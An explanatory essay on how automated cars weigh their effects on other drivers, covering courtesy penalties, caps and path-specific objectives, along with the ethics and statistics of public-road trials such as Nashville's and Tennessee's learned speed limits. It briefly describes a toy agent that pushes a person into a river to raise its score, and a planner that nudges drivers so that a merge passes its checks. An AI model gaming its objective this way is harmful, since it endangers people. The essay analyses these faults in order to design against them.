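A more considerate car may still interfere with other drivers. In the simulations of *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021), selfish automated cars did not make room for a vehicle joining a highway, which crashed at the end of the ramp. Cars trained to value everyone's outcomes learned to slow down and change lane to let it in. In *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022), an altruistic car slowed a whole line of human drivers to open a space for another vehicle. It had to give up more of its own time when those drivers were aggressive, and did not need to intervene when they were cautious.

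Preventing a crash is a good reason to slow a few people down. But the same objective would also slow them for a much smaller benefit if enough other people shared it. In the worked example, if holding back helped forty drivers instead of ten, the total for holding back would rise from 3 seconds to 18, and the neighbour would have even less influence on the choice.

A setting's name is also an unreliable guide to its effects. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* compared several courtesy strategies. In moderate and heavy traffic, the one it calls egoism gave better mobility and fairness than altruism at the same level of courtesy, but worse safety. Both strategies worked better when every vehicle had the same level of courtesy than when the level varied around the same average, which is some evidence against letting each owner choose.

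### Charging the car for a neighbour's loss

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, give one driver special protection. Their planner minimises the car's own cost plus a penalty for making that driver worse off:

$$C = C_{\text{self}} + \lambda \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}.$$

Here $C_H$ is the driver's cost under the car's plan, $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is what that cost could otherwise have been, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The car gets no reward for making the driver better off than under the alternative. Sun and colleagues justify this by noting that people mind losses more than they value gains.

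In their simulations, a car with a higher $\lambda$ left more space when merging, and it merged behind the human driver if the driver was going fast enough. But the penalty can also go wrong. In one simulation, an obstruction forced the car to use the oncoming lane, where a human driver was approaching. With a high enough $\lambda$, the car backed up to block a third vehicle so that the approaching driver could pass undisturbed. The penalty covered the approaching driver but not the blocked vehicle.

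In the worked choice, subtracting $\lambda$ times the neighbour's loss from everyone's total gives

$$\text{wait: } 0, \qquad \text{cut ahead: } 1 - 3\lambda, \qquad \text{hold back: } 3 - \lambda.$$

The car waits once $\lambda$ exceeds 3. If holding back helped forty drivers, $\lambda$ would have to exceed 18. Sun's formula instead subtracts the penalty from the car's own time, which makes the car wait once $\lambda$ exceeds 4/3. The car would then never hold back, because the formula does not count the ten other drivers.

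The alternative used for comparison matters as much as $\lambda$. Sun and colleagues try three alternatives, in which the automated car is absent, does everything it can to help the driver, or carries on as it was. In one scenario, a human driver wants to turn right into the path of an automated car coming from the left. Suppose the driver loses 3 seconds if the car goes first, and the car loses 2 seconds if it gives way. If the alternative is that the car carries on, the driver would have lost those 3 seconds anyway, so the penalty is zero and the car goes first. If the alternative is that the car is absent, going first carries a penalty of $3\lambda$, and the car gives way once $\lambda$ exceeds 2/3. The simulated cars likewise went first under the "carries on" comparison and gave way under the other two.

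An engineer could learn $\lambda$ from human drivers. Sun and colleagues fitted their model to 100 recorded lane changes on a California interstate and tested it on 53 others. The planned paths were closer to the real ones when the model included courtesy, which suggests that people do take each other into account. But Sun and colleagues warn that an automated car should not necessarily copy how people drive.

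*Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) measures courtesy differently, by how much the car's presence changes the other driver's predicted behaviour. This avoids having to rate how bad the change is, but a driver who happily speeds up can count as being as disturbed as one who has to brake. The measure is more useful for finding encounters to examine than for deciding which of them caused harm.

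### Hard caps

A cap rules out any plan that makes someone lose more than a set amount, however much others gain. If no driver may lose more than 0.5 seconds, the car in the worked example has to wait, even if holding back would help a thousand people. With a cap of 1 second, the car could hold back but not cut ahead. A cap firmly protects the neighbour, but it may give up large benefits to spare one person a very small loss.

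A cap on the braking that a merge forces on another driver translates into a minimum gap. Suppose the driver behind is closing at a speed $\Delta$, reacts after a delay $\tau$ and should never have to brake harder than $b$. If the merging car then keeps its speed, the gap behind it must be at least

$$g_{\min} = s_0 + \tau\Delta + \frac{\Delta^2}{2b},$$

where $s_0$ is a reserve distance. With a reserve of 5 metres, a delay of 1.5 seconds and a limit of 1 metre per second squared, a closing speed of 5 metres per second requires 25 metres. A closing speed of 10 requires 70.

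*Integrated Eco-Driving and Powertrain Optimization for Hybrid Vehicles in Complex Urban Traffic* (2026) also requires a larger gap when the vehicle behind is faster. Its planner may reduce the recommended margin when necessary, but must keep the distance needed to avoid a collision. For a learned controller, an engineer can put the limit outside the reward. In *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025), software calculates a safe range of accelerations and replaces any command outside it with the nearest safe value, so the controller cannot trade safety for a higher score.

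Chari and colleagues wrote their targets for drivers as constraints, and the same mathematics can be used to protect drivers. If $a_H$ is a driver's acceleration, the condition $a_H + 1 \ge 0$ means that the driver does not brake harder than 1 metre per second squared. This limit should apply only to braking that the car causes. Otherwise, the software would have to intervene whenever a driver braked that hard for some other reason, which would increase the influence that the limit is meant to reduce.

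A cap on delay also has to specify when to measure the delay. In the earlier example of a car holding a steady 7 metres per second, the gap ahead of it grew by 30 metres and then shrank again. At its longest, the extra gap delayed the following driver by about 4.3 seconds, but the delay was gone by the end of the cycle. A cap of 0.5 seconds at every moment would forbid this, while the same cap applied over a whole stretch of road would allow it. For a wave-damping car, a direct limit on the gap may be easier to check, since any observer with a camera can measure it.

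Averages can hide rare but serious losses. Suppose a manoeuvre delays the other driver by 0.2 seconds in 95 per cent of cases and by 6 seconds in the rest. The average delay is 0.49 seconds, just under the cap. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) uses a stricter measure called conditional value-at-risk, which averages only the worst outcomes. In this example, the average over the worst 5 per cent of cases is 6 seconds.

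Small delays can also add up. If twenty automated cars each delay the same commuter by 0.4 seconds, every car stays within the cap, but the commuter loses 8 seconds. No single car can detect this, so someone has to check the total across the fleet.

Regulators already use rules of this type. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), the World Forum that oversees United Nations vehicle regulations adopted an amendment that limits regular automated lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. Because the rule restricts where a car may attempt the manoeuvre, it does not depend on the software correctly weighing the other driver's interests.

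Sometimes no action satisfies every limit. If a lorry sheds its load, the automated car has to brake, and so does the driver behind it. The engineer therefore has to rank the limits in advance, with collision avoidance first.

### Taking the driver's reaction out of the score

Weights, penalties and caps all still let the car raise its score by making people react, as long as the reactions don't count too heavily against it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing that incentive. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate interference could easily do harm. Their method calculates the score as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

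If $a$ is the car's action, $z(a)$ is the driver's reaction to it and $\bar{a}$ is the default action, then an ordinary influence-aware planner and a path-specific one choose

$$\arg\max_a U\big(a, z(a)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \arg\max_a U\big(a, z(\bar{a})\big).$$

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a software agent whose task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent calculates its score as if the person were still in the way, so pushing would not raise its score and it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent detects this and takes the short route. A car built this way could likewise use a gap that a driver opened unprompted, but would have no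 incentive to make a driver open one.

Suppose the default in the worked choice is to wait, and the engineer treats every driver's reaction as delicate. The neighbour would not have braked if the car had waited, so the score treats cutting ahead as a merge into a space that does not exist. Holding back also loses its benefit, because the ten drivers save time only by responding to the room the car makes. Holding back therefore scores −1 for the car's lost second, and the car waits.

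The method would therefore also remove the incentive for wave damping, since its benefits depend on how the drivers behind react. The engineer could instead treat only the neighbour's reaction as delicate. Suppose the neighbour's lost second comes entirely from slowing down in response to the car, and the other ten drivers' savings do not depend on that reaction. Then holding back scores −1 + 5 = +4, more than its true total of +3, because excluding the neighbour's reaction also excludes their loss. Removing the car's incentive to make a driver brake may therefore also lead it to ignore the time lost through that braking. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what counts as delicate is an ethical question.

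They also warn that the method is safe only if behaviour not aimed at influencing the delicate part is unlikely to harm it. In their simulated recommendation system, removing the incentive to change users' tastes slowed the change but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some change. The method has the same weakness in dense traffic, where a careless touch of the brakes can grow into a wave of braking even if the car has no incentive to cause one.

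The choice of default can also hide a problem. If the default is an aggressive driving style that already makes others brake, the score treats their braking as normal. Engineers can't fully check the result by experiment, because a driver can't respond to both the default and the car's actual action at the same time, so they have to rely on a causal model.

### Why the car still has to predict reactions

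A planner that ignored reactions altogether would be dangerous. Suppose there is a 20-metre gap in the next lane, and the driver behind it would keep a steady speed if the car stayed in its lane. The car signals, and the driver accelerates at 2 metres per second squared to close the gap. Three seconds later, the gap has shrunk by 9 metres. A planner that scored the lane change using the driver's default reaction would still base its calculation on a 20-metre gap.

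The prediction also has to depend on how the automated car behaves. In a driving simulator study, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues found that people responded significantly differently to a car that yielded, one that did not, and one that responded to them (*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, 2026).

An engineer can get around this by using two predictions for different purposes:

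$$\max_a\; U\big(a, z(\bar{a})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_i\big(a, z(a)\big) \le c_i \;\text{ for every driver } i.$$

Here $L_i$ is the predicted loss or crash risk for driver $i$, and $c_i$ is the cap. A driver's expected reaction can rule a plan out but cannot improve its score. The cap also restores the protection that was lost when the neighbour's loss was removed from the score. With a cap of 0.5 seconds, the car waits. A small loophole remains, because the car might first edge towards a driver to make them drop back, so that a merge it already prefers passes the check.

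Influence can also prevent harm. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* argues that a car must sometimes shape a driver's behaviour when uncertainty about their intentions is dangerous. A car with a strictly path-specific objective would have no reason to sound its horn at a driver drifting into its lane, because the horn works only through that driver's reaction. A separate emergency rule would be a better fix than restoring the incentive to influence drivers in everyday driving. Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong (2025), in *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy*, warn that influence based on game theory often fades over time and can seem manipulative, which may lead people to drive more riskily. They propose transparent signals instead, such as edging forward at a junction.

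### Logs and tests

Each method needs its own checks, because a fault in one may leave no trace in the records kept for another.

| Method | Fault to look for | What to log | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | One driver repeatedly pays for many small gains | Predicted gain or loss for each driver, for both chosen and rejected plans | Vary the angle, switch between adding and averaging, and see which decisions change |
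| Courtesy penalty | A convenient comparison, or harm to someone it leaves out | The alternative used and the delay to every nearby vehicle | Repeat each scenario with a different alternative and an extra vehicle |
| Caps | Losses that cluster just below the limit or add up across cars | Predicted and measured losses, and every override | Send several automated cars past the same driver |
| Path-specific score | Side effects, or a default that already pushes people | The default action, the predicted reaction to it and the actual reaction | Replace the driver model with one that ignores the car; the plan with the best score should not change |

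The replacement test is harder to apply to cars that learned about drivers by trial and error. The cars in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* had no separate driver model for an inspector to remove. The inspector would instead have to change the simulated drivers so that they no longer make room, then see whether the car keeps trying to move them.

Logged losses also depend on the software's own predictions. If it expects a driver to brake at 1 metre per second squared and the driver brakes at 2, it may log a forbidden manoeuvre as permitted. The measured braking would reveal that error. Lost time is harder to check, because it depends on how the driver would have driven if the automated car had behaved differently.

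## Running a trial among drivers who have not agreed to it

Researchers can estimate effects they can't measure from a car's logs, such as delays to other drivers, by running a trial that compares traffic with and without automated control. On a public road, though, that means experimenting on commuters who have not agreed to take part.

### Whether surrounding drivers are research subjects

In the United States, regulations known as the Common Rule protect the subjects of research that federal agencies conduct or fund. Researchers normally need each subject's informed consent, as well as approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of a study. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020), a human subject is a living person about whom a researcher does at least one of the following:

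- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and then uses or analyses it
- obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information.

Intervention includes manipulating a person's environment for research purposes.

A driver behind a wave-damping car seems to qualify as a human research subject. Researchers change the traffic ahead to see what happens, and roadside cameras record how the driver's car moves. Hiding number plates doesn't by itself rule this out, because information obtained through an intervention doesn't have to be identifiable to count.

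Researchers might reply that they are studying traffic, not people. The federal Office for Human Research Protections' *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021) summarises a workshop at which the research-ethics specialist Daniel Nelson described a study that puts air monitors on farm tractors. If the study is about the tractor and the air around it, it has no human subjects, even though somebody is driving. The comparison is weaker for wave damping, because a car's speed largely reflects its driver's behaviour. It fails for an influence-aware planner, because its designers want to measure the driver's response.

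Medical researchers face a similar problem when they assign whole hospitals or towns to a treatment. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) counts anyone who is the direct target of an experimental manipulation of their environment as a participant. This definition clearly covers a driver whom a planner singles out, but it may not cover drivers in a trial of wave damping, because the direct target could be the traffic wave rather than the driver.

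Others would not widen the definition of a participant. *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies* discusses people who stop HIV treatment for a study and might infect their partners. It argues that being put at risk by a study is different from being studied, so the partners need protection but are not participants. By that reasoning, only some of the drivers affected by the Nashville trial were participants. Cameras recorded drivers on one stretch of the interstate, but the controlled cars' planned routes continued beyond it, where a driver could be stuck behind one without anyone collecting data.

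The distinction matters because people who are exposed to a study without being its subjects have little legal protection. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* notes that US rules set no specific limit on the risks to these bystanders and do not require their consent. It cites the bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch, who finds this hard to reconcile with the equal moral standing of participants and bystanders.

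As a partial remedy, the federal advisory committee SACHRP recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) that review boards consider the risks to people outside a study whenever those risks are more than minimal. The committee is especially concerned about people who don't know they are exposed and can't protect themselves, which describes most surrounding drivers. The simplest course is for one board to review the risks to everyone near the cars, whether or not they are in a camera's view.

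### When a board may waive consent

The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lets a board waive consent if a study meets five conditions. The table applies them to two kinds of trial.

| Condition | Wave damping | Merging to make a driver brake |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is no more than minimal | Plausible, if earlier tests show no extra hard braking | Doubtful if the driver must brake to avoid a crash |
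| The study is impracticable without a waiver | Yes, on a public road | Less clear, since volunteers on a track can answer many of the same questions |
| Researchers use identifiable information only if the study needs it | They need vehicle paths, not names or plates | They need vehicle paths, not names or plates |
| The waiver does not harm subjects' rights or welfare | Depends on the limits on delay | Depends on whether the driver can refuse safely |
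| Subjects get further information afterwards, where appropriate | Publish the dates, road and results | Publish these and investigate complaints |

The minimal-risk condition leaves the most room for argument. It requires that harm or discomfort be no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life. Commuting is part of daily life, so a trial that added as much risk as a normal commute might qualify, even though it would double a driver's risk that morning. A more cautious board could require that a driver's total risk during the trial stay within the range that drivers already face on that road from day to day.

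A separate waiver of consent has no risk condition. It covers research on public benefit or service programmes that state or local officials run or approve, provided that the study would be impracticable without the waiver. A state transport department might argue that managing traffic is such a programme, but a board might not agree, and relying on the waiver would be a poor substitute for examining the risk. Weijer and colleagues say that officials who can speak for a group should not consent on behalf of its members, and that consent should be waived only when the risk is minimal.

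The Common Rule doesn't generally apply to a manufacturer that pays for its own trial. Koopman (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told Congress that existing regulations placed no meaningful limits on companies developing fully autonomous vehicles. A road authority that hosts a private trial could still make an independent ethics review a condition of its cooperation.

### What safety engineers add

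In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person supervising the car was distracted. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car, saying that this reduced the potential for erratic behaviour.

*Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) uses the case to argue that public tests should borrow three protections from medicine. People should know they are in an experiment and have a real chance to opt out. They should keep the benefit of existing safety systems, as patients in a drug trial keep effective treatment. Developers should also report harm, and one option is to halt testing when the harm passes an agreed threshold.

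The Nashville cars were better than Uber's in one respect, because the factory cruise control still managed the following distance on nearly all of them. But other drivers in dense traffic can't easily opt out of a trial. Signs before the last convenient exit would give them some choice, and could state the road and hours of the trial without identifying the cars. Marking the cars could change how closely people cut in, as the fake sensor did in the Dutch field test. Leaving the signs up on days when the control is off would keep them from biasing the comparison with days when it is on.

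A safe test needs more than a person at the wheel. In *Safety Argument Consideration for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) say developers must show that the supervisor is alert, can respond in time and can handle the failures that occur. The automation must also fail in ways that a person can realistically catch. They warn that supervision becomes harder as automation improves, so developers may need to give more attention to the supervisor's alertness when the car rarely fails.

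In *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024), Koopman urges every company testing automated cars on public roads to follow J3018, an industry guide to road testing. Wave-damping cars fall outside its scope. The 2020 edition, SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*, covers prototypes at Levels 3 to 5, in which the system does all the driving while engaged. The 2019 edition expressly excludes Levels 1 and 2, in which a person still does part of the driving or supervises constantly. A team testing speed control could voluntarily adopt the guide's approach to training, but would have to write its own rules about surrounding drivers.

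### What the Nashville record shows

The consortium rehearsed the 2022 trial with a smaller one in the summer of 2021. *Medium-scale to large-scale implementation of cyber-physical human experiments in live traffic* (McQuade, Denaro and colleagues, 2022) describes a week of preparation followed by a week of driving on Interstate 24. Eleven cars travelled in a set order in one lane. Four had experimental controllers, and their drivers were doctoral students who had helped to design or install them. The students had practised on a track and in live traffic, and had instructions to switch the controllers off whenever conditions seemed unsafe.

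Every car also carried a passenger with a radio to report hazards. Police stopped traffic at junctions so the cars could reach the interstate together. The team reported no incidents.

Each controlled car had one of the team's human-driven cars behind it, so unless someone cut in, the person most exposed to its braking already knew about the experiment. McQuade and colleagues do not mention this ethical advantage. But most of the team's drivers were students or junior researchers on the project, and Weijer and colleagues ask review boards to pay special attention to people whose place in an organisation may make it hard to refuse to take part.

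In the week before the larger trial, the team planned to train drivers in six groups of 16 or 17. The drivers would drive their route and practise leaving the parking lot, changing drivers and parking again. Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency* calls the drivers volunteers, but Lee and colleagues say the consortium hired them. A trial report should state the terms of payment and withdrawal, because both matter for consent.

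The state was closely involved. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that the Tennessee Department of Transportation built the camera system with Vanderbilt. The department also supplied traffic counts and signal timings, which the team used to estimate delays. McQuade and colleagues calculated that 100 cars on the original route would add 143 left turns an hour at a junction that normally handled 355, an increase of 40 per cent. They split the route because of that estimate, so they did consider the effect on other drivers.

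The team also worried that large gaps might anger those drivers or encourage them to cut in, according to INFORMS's *Massive CAV Experiment in Nashville Pits Machine Learning against Traffic Jams* (2023). Zhe Fu, a doctoral student on the project, recalls adjusting the software daily in response to feedback from the drivers of the test cars. The article doesn't describe any way for the people behind them to comment.

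The record contains little about the ethics of involving those people. McQuade and colleagues, the INFORMS article and Vanderbilt's statement do not mention a review board, a consent waiver or public notice before the trial. They also do not explain who may see the camera footage, how long it is kept or whether it shows plates and faces. A board may still have reviewed the trial, and the footage may have been protected, since engineering papers and press statements can leave such details out.

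The omission still matters because the consortium hopes others will learn from its work. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* presents the trial as a roadmap for large experiments in live traffic. The next team should publish its board's decision, the reasons for any waiver and the rules for the footage. Those rules need to stay in force after the trial, because the cameras are permanent.

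### From simulation to a full fleet

Before testing on a public road, the team should fix its measures and stopping rules and give them to the review board and the road authority. At a minimum, it should record:

- cut-ins ahead of each controlled car, and the gap each one leaves
- hard braking by the five vehicles behind it, using a fixed threshold such as 3 metres per second squared
- the headways of those five vehicles
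- travel time in every lane
- fuel use across all the traffic
- each time a supervisor switches off control, and why.

Testing can then proceed in four stages.

| Stage | Comparison | Evidence needed to go on | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The same traffic without control | Benefits persist when simulated drivers are impatient, distracted or slow to react | Hard braking rises under any realistic driver model |
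| Closed track | The same drivers and cars with control off | Supervisors catch deliberately introduced faults in time | A car comes too close or a supervisor responds late |
| A few cars | Loops with and without control, in random order | Cut-ins and hard braking stay within the agreed limits | A collision occurs near a controlled car, or a limit is passed |
| Full fleet | Days with and without control, chosen at random | Benefits outweigh measured losses, and no lane bears too much delay | Any earlier stopping condition occurs, or queues pass an agreed length |

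Testing can move gradually from simulation to real driving. *A Decentralized Time- and Energy-Optimal Control Framework for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes a sequence that starts with software, adds real hardware and ends with a car responding to virtual traffic on a closed test site, where a mistake endangers nobody outside the car.

On the track, volunteers can stand in for the unsuspecting drivers on the road. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (2022) reports tests with lines of 7 to 20 vehicles, six of them automated. For the longer lines, the researchers repeated the test with people driving the automated cars, for a direct comparison. Like Stern and colleagues, they used a single line of cars, so a team preparing for a motorway should add a second lane and ask some volunteers to cut in.

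The stage with a few cars could copy the 2021 pilot by putting an informed driver behind each controlled car. Having no crashes at this stage would be only weak evidence of safety. Eleven cars, each making three or four loops a day of about 18 miles per loop, would cover at most about 4,000 miles in five days. Even with no crashes over that distance, the true crash rate could be as high as one every 1,300 miles at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

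An influence-aware planner needs another test before it acts on the public. While a person drives, the software can run in the background and predict how nearby drivers will respond to that person's merges. This tests the driver model without letting the software influence anyone. If the predictions are good enough, the planner could attempt merges that it can still abandon.

The trial should build up to the full fleet in steps, because a pilot in one lane cannot show what happens when controlled cars travel side by side. This could happen under the Nashville plan, which spread 100 cars across three lanes. The fleet should also drive on the days when the control software is off. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of the software with the effect of adding 100 cars to the rush hour.

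Adjusting the software every day, as the Nashville team did, is sensible during development but makes it hard to treat the days as one experiment. A team should finish adjusting the software with a few cars, then leave it unchanged while collecting the main results. If safety requires a change, the team should restart the comparison.

A reviewer with no stake in the results should be able to stop the trial. After a serious incident, supervisors should return to ordinary driving when it is safe, and the fleet should stay off the road until the reviewer understands the cause. SACHRP notes that review boards must already have procedures for promptly reporting unexpected problems that put "subjects or others" at risk, so a report is due even if the injured driver was not a subject.

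### Why fuel results come sooner than crash results

Every moving vehicle uses fuel, so each morning gives an average fuel use over thousands of vehicles. Suppose that average has a standard deviation of 5 per cent from morning to morning. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an 8 per cent saving, as in the earlier example with three controlled vehicles in 100, at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about seven mornings with control and seven without. To detect the 2.7 per cent saving from one controlled vehicle in 100, they would need about 54 of each.

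Crashes are much rarer. Suppose a road has two crashes per million vehicle-miles, a round figure chosen for illustration. Vanderbilt University reports that the cameras recorded 143,010 vehicle-miles on 16 November 2022. At that rate, a similar morning would have 0.29 crashes on average, or one every three or four mornings.

Let $N$ be the expected number of crashes without control and $rN$ the number with control over the same distance. For the same 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, the gap between the two counts has to be about 2.8 times its random variation:

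$$N(1-r) = 2.8\sqrt{N(1+r)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N = \frac{7.84\,(1+r)}{(1-r)^2}.$$

To detect a 20 per cent reduction in the crash rate ($r = 0.8$), the team would need $N$ to be about 353. Without control, vehicles would have to travel 176 million miles to have that many crashes, and the team would need the same distance with control. At 143,010 vehicle-miles a morning, the comparison would take about 2,470 mornings, or ten years of weekdays. If the crash rate were twice as high, it would still take five years.

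Recording all day would be quicker, since the cameras can log 260 million vehicle-miles a year. But many of those miles would be in free-flowing traffic, where there are no waves to damp.

The same formula shows why hard braking is useful as an early warning. If the vehicles behind the controlled cars brake hard 50 times a morning, researchers could detect a 20 per cent fall after about seven mornings of each kind. It would take longer in practice, because one wave can make many drivers brake at once. Even then, less hard braking would not prove that the road was safer if drivers had also begun to follow more closely. A team that finishes a successful trial will therefore know much more about fuel than about crashes, so whoever allows the cars to stay on the road will have to keep counting crashes.

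## Who should set the limits

The Tennessee Department of Transportation already influences how people drive on Interstate 24, the road used for the wave-damping trial. Since 8 March 2024, it has used software trained by reinforcement learning to set the variable speed limits on a 17-mile stretch near Nashville, and signs above the road show those limits to every driver. A public body had to choose which decisions to leave to the software, and somebody has to make the same choice for automated cars.

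### A public system that steers drivers

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system's 67 controllers, one for each sign gantry, about half a mile apart. Every 30 seconds, each controller chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph, based on radar measurements of nearby traffic and the limit that the next controller downstream has just chosen. In their first six months, the controllers made about 35 million decisions, which affected 28 million trips.

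The training rewarded low limits in congestion, gradual reductions on the approach to it and high limits on a clear road. The engineers used a separate method to keep the signs within the rules. A national manual lets the limit drop by no more than 10 mph from one sign to the next as drivers approach slow traffic. If the next sign downstream will show 40 mph, the software deletes 60 and 70 from the controller's options before the controller chooses. This method, called invalid action masking, allows no exceptions, like a hard cap on a car's objective.

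The department's traffic management centre requires the posted limit to stay close to the actual speed of the traffic, so that staff can easily explain it to motorists, and every lane to show the same limit. A local design rule forbids any sign from showing a higher limit than both its neighbours, such as 60 between 30 and 50. Additional software corrects choices that break the rules, and the centre's own system checks every limit again before posting it.

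Zhang and colleagues report that up to 98 per cent of the learned decisions needed no correction across all hours of the day, excluding gantries where the maximum is below 70 mph. At the same gantries in peak hours, the share was 93 per cent westbound and 86.5 per cent eastbound. The fixed rules therefore corrected a larger share of decisions in heavy traffic than the all-day figure, which includes quiet nights, suggests.

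The rules may also keep traffic slower than it could be. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) estimates that ideal speed limits could have removed 58.5 per cent of the delay on 5.6 kilometres of the same road over eight congested days, saving each vehicle between half a minute and two minutes. These figures come from a calculation rather than a trial, but a department that keeps its limits close to the current traffic speed probably has to forgo some of that saving. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement rules out more exotic ways of damping waves. The department has to answer to motorists who complain, so it may accept a slower road than a company might have preferred.

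### What the crash figures show

According to the abstract of Zhang's paper, the system reduced the crash rate by 26 per cent and the rate of secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier crash, by 50 per cent. These preliminary figures compare the years before and after the signs started working on 20 June 2023. The researchers separated crashes that happened while the nearest sign showed a reduced limit from those while it showed the maximum. For the earlier year, they ran the software on old traffic data to work out what the signs would have shown.

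| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit reduced, or would have been | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Limit at its maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26 per cent appears to be the sum of the 14 per cent fall and the 12 per cent rise. This may assume that crashes under reduced limits would also have risen by 12 per cent without the signs, but in that case the fall would be about 24 per cent. But the total number of crashes barely changed while traffic grew by 6.6 per cent, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5.5 per cent.

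The comparison has other weaknesses. It includes no similar road without the signs, so their effect can't be separated from other changes between the two years. The 14 per cent fall was from about 221 crashes to 190, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. The fall in secondary crashes is too big to be chance, but faster clearing of crashed vehicles could have caused some of it. The learned controllers ran for less than a third of the second year, and an older program with fixed rules set the limits for the rest, so the figures describe the signs in general, not the learned software.

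The researchers who built the controllers also evaluated them, partly with money from the department that runs the road. That doesn't make the results wrong, and Zhang and colleagues published enough detail for readers to find these problems. But controllers still need an independent check when the road is publicly owned.

### From signs to pace cars

Speed limits on signs also slow traffic through the vehicles that obey them. Zhang and colleagues trained the controllers assuming that only 5 per cent of drivers would obey the signs. They note that obedient drivers hold back the people behind them, which may keep far more of the traffic to the limit. They would like to connect some automated cars to the system so that those cars obey the limits and slow the traffic around them.

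*Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments* (2026) models this kind of traffic by assuming that connected automated cars always obey and human drivers only sometimes do. If 3 per cent of cars are automated and 5 per cent of the other drivers comply, the share that obeys is

$$0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.05 = 0.0785,$$

or nearly 8 per cent, up from 5. Each automated car would then be enforcing a public speed limit on the drivers behind it, whether or not its owner meant it to.

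For decades, police have used their own cars to change how other people drive. In a traffic break, an officer switches on the patrol car's lights and weaves across all the lanes to slow everyone behind, for example while workers clear debris from the road ahead. On Interstate 70 in Colorado, police cars have also led traffic at a steady speed to prevent stop-and-go waves.

A pace car takes away more choice than a single wave-damping car because nobody can pass it. People put up with this because they can see who is slowing them down, the officer driving it has legal authority, and the slowdown ends soon. Pace cars are therefore a good precedent for wave damping by or for a public authority, but not for a private company that lines up its cars across a motorway.

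### Traffic law and slow driving

Ordinary traffic law already limits how much a car may slow others down. California's vehicle code forbids driving so slowly that it impedes the normal and reasonable movement of traffic, unless safety, a hill or the law requires the lower speed. German law forbids obstructing the flow of traffic by driving slowly without good reason.

A car that holds the average speed of a stop-and-go wave is fairly safe legally under such rules, since it covers the same distance in the same time as the car ahead. Jam-absorbing driving is legally riskier because the car slows down well before it reaches the jam, and a driver stuck behind it would see an open road ahead. The operator would have to argue that slowing down was necessary for safety, even though the danger was to people much further back.

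A road authority could remove most of this uncertainty by posting the lower speed as a limit. The car would then be slowing down to comply with the law. A manufacturer cannot give itself this protection, so it has a practical reason to want a public authority involved.

### Laws on automated vehicles

The main new laws on automated driving apply to systems that do all the driving. They mostly don't cover cars like those in the Nashville trial, which have a person at the wheel and software that controls only the speed, even though such a car may have a large effect on the traffic behind it.

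In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to consider a statement of safety principles before authorising a self-driving vehicle. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains a draft with ten principles. Under the draft, vehicles should behave predictably and signal their intentions clearly, which would count against a feigned merge. They should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, which would matter if a planner kept merging in front of the most cautious drivers. The draft does not mention delay. The department also left out a principle on explainability because it thinks other parts of the law can deal with it better. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) gives 9 September 2026 as the closing date for comments. The government expects the full framework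 by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026).

A United Nations forum approved rules for automated driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They are not yet in force. Under the notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth do.

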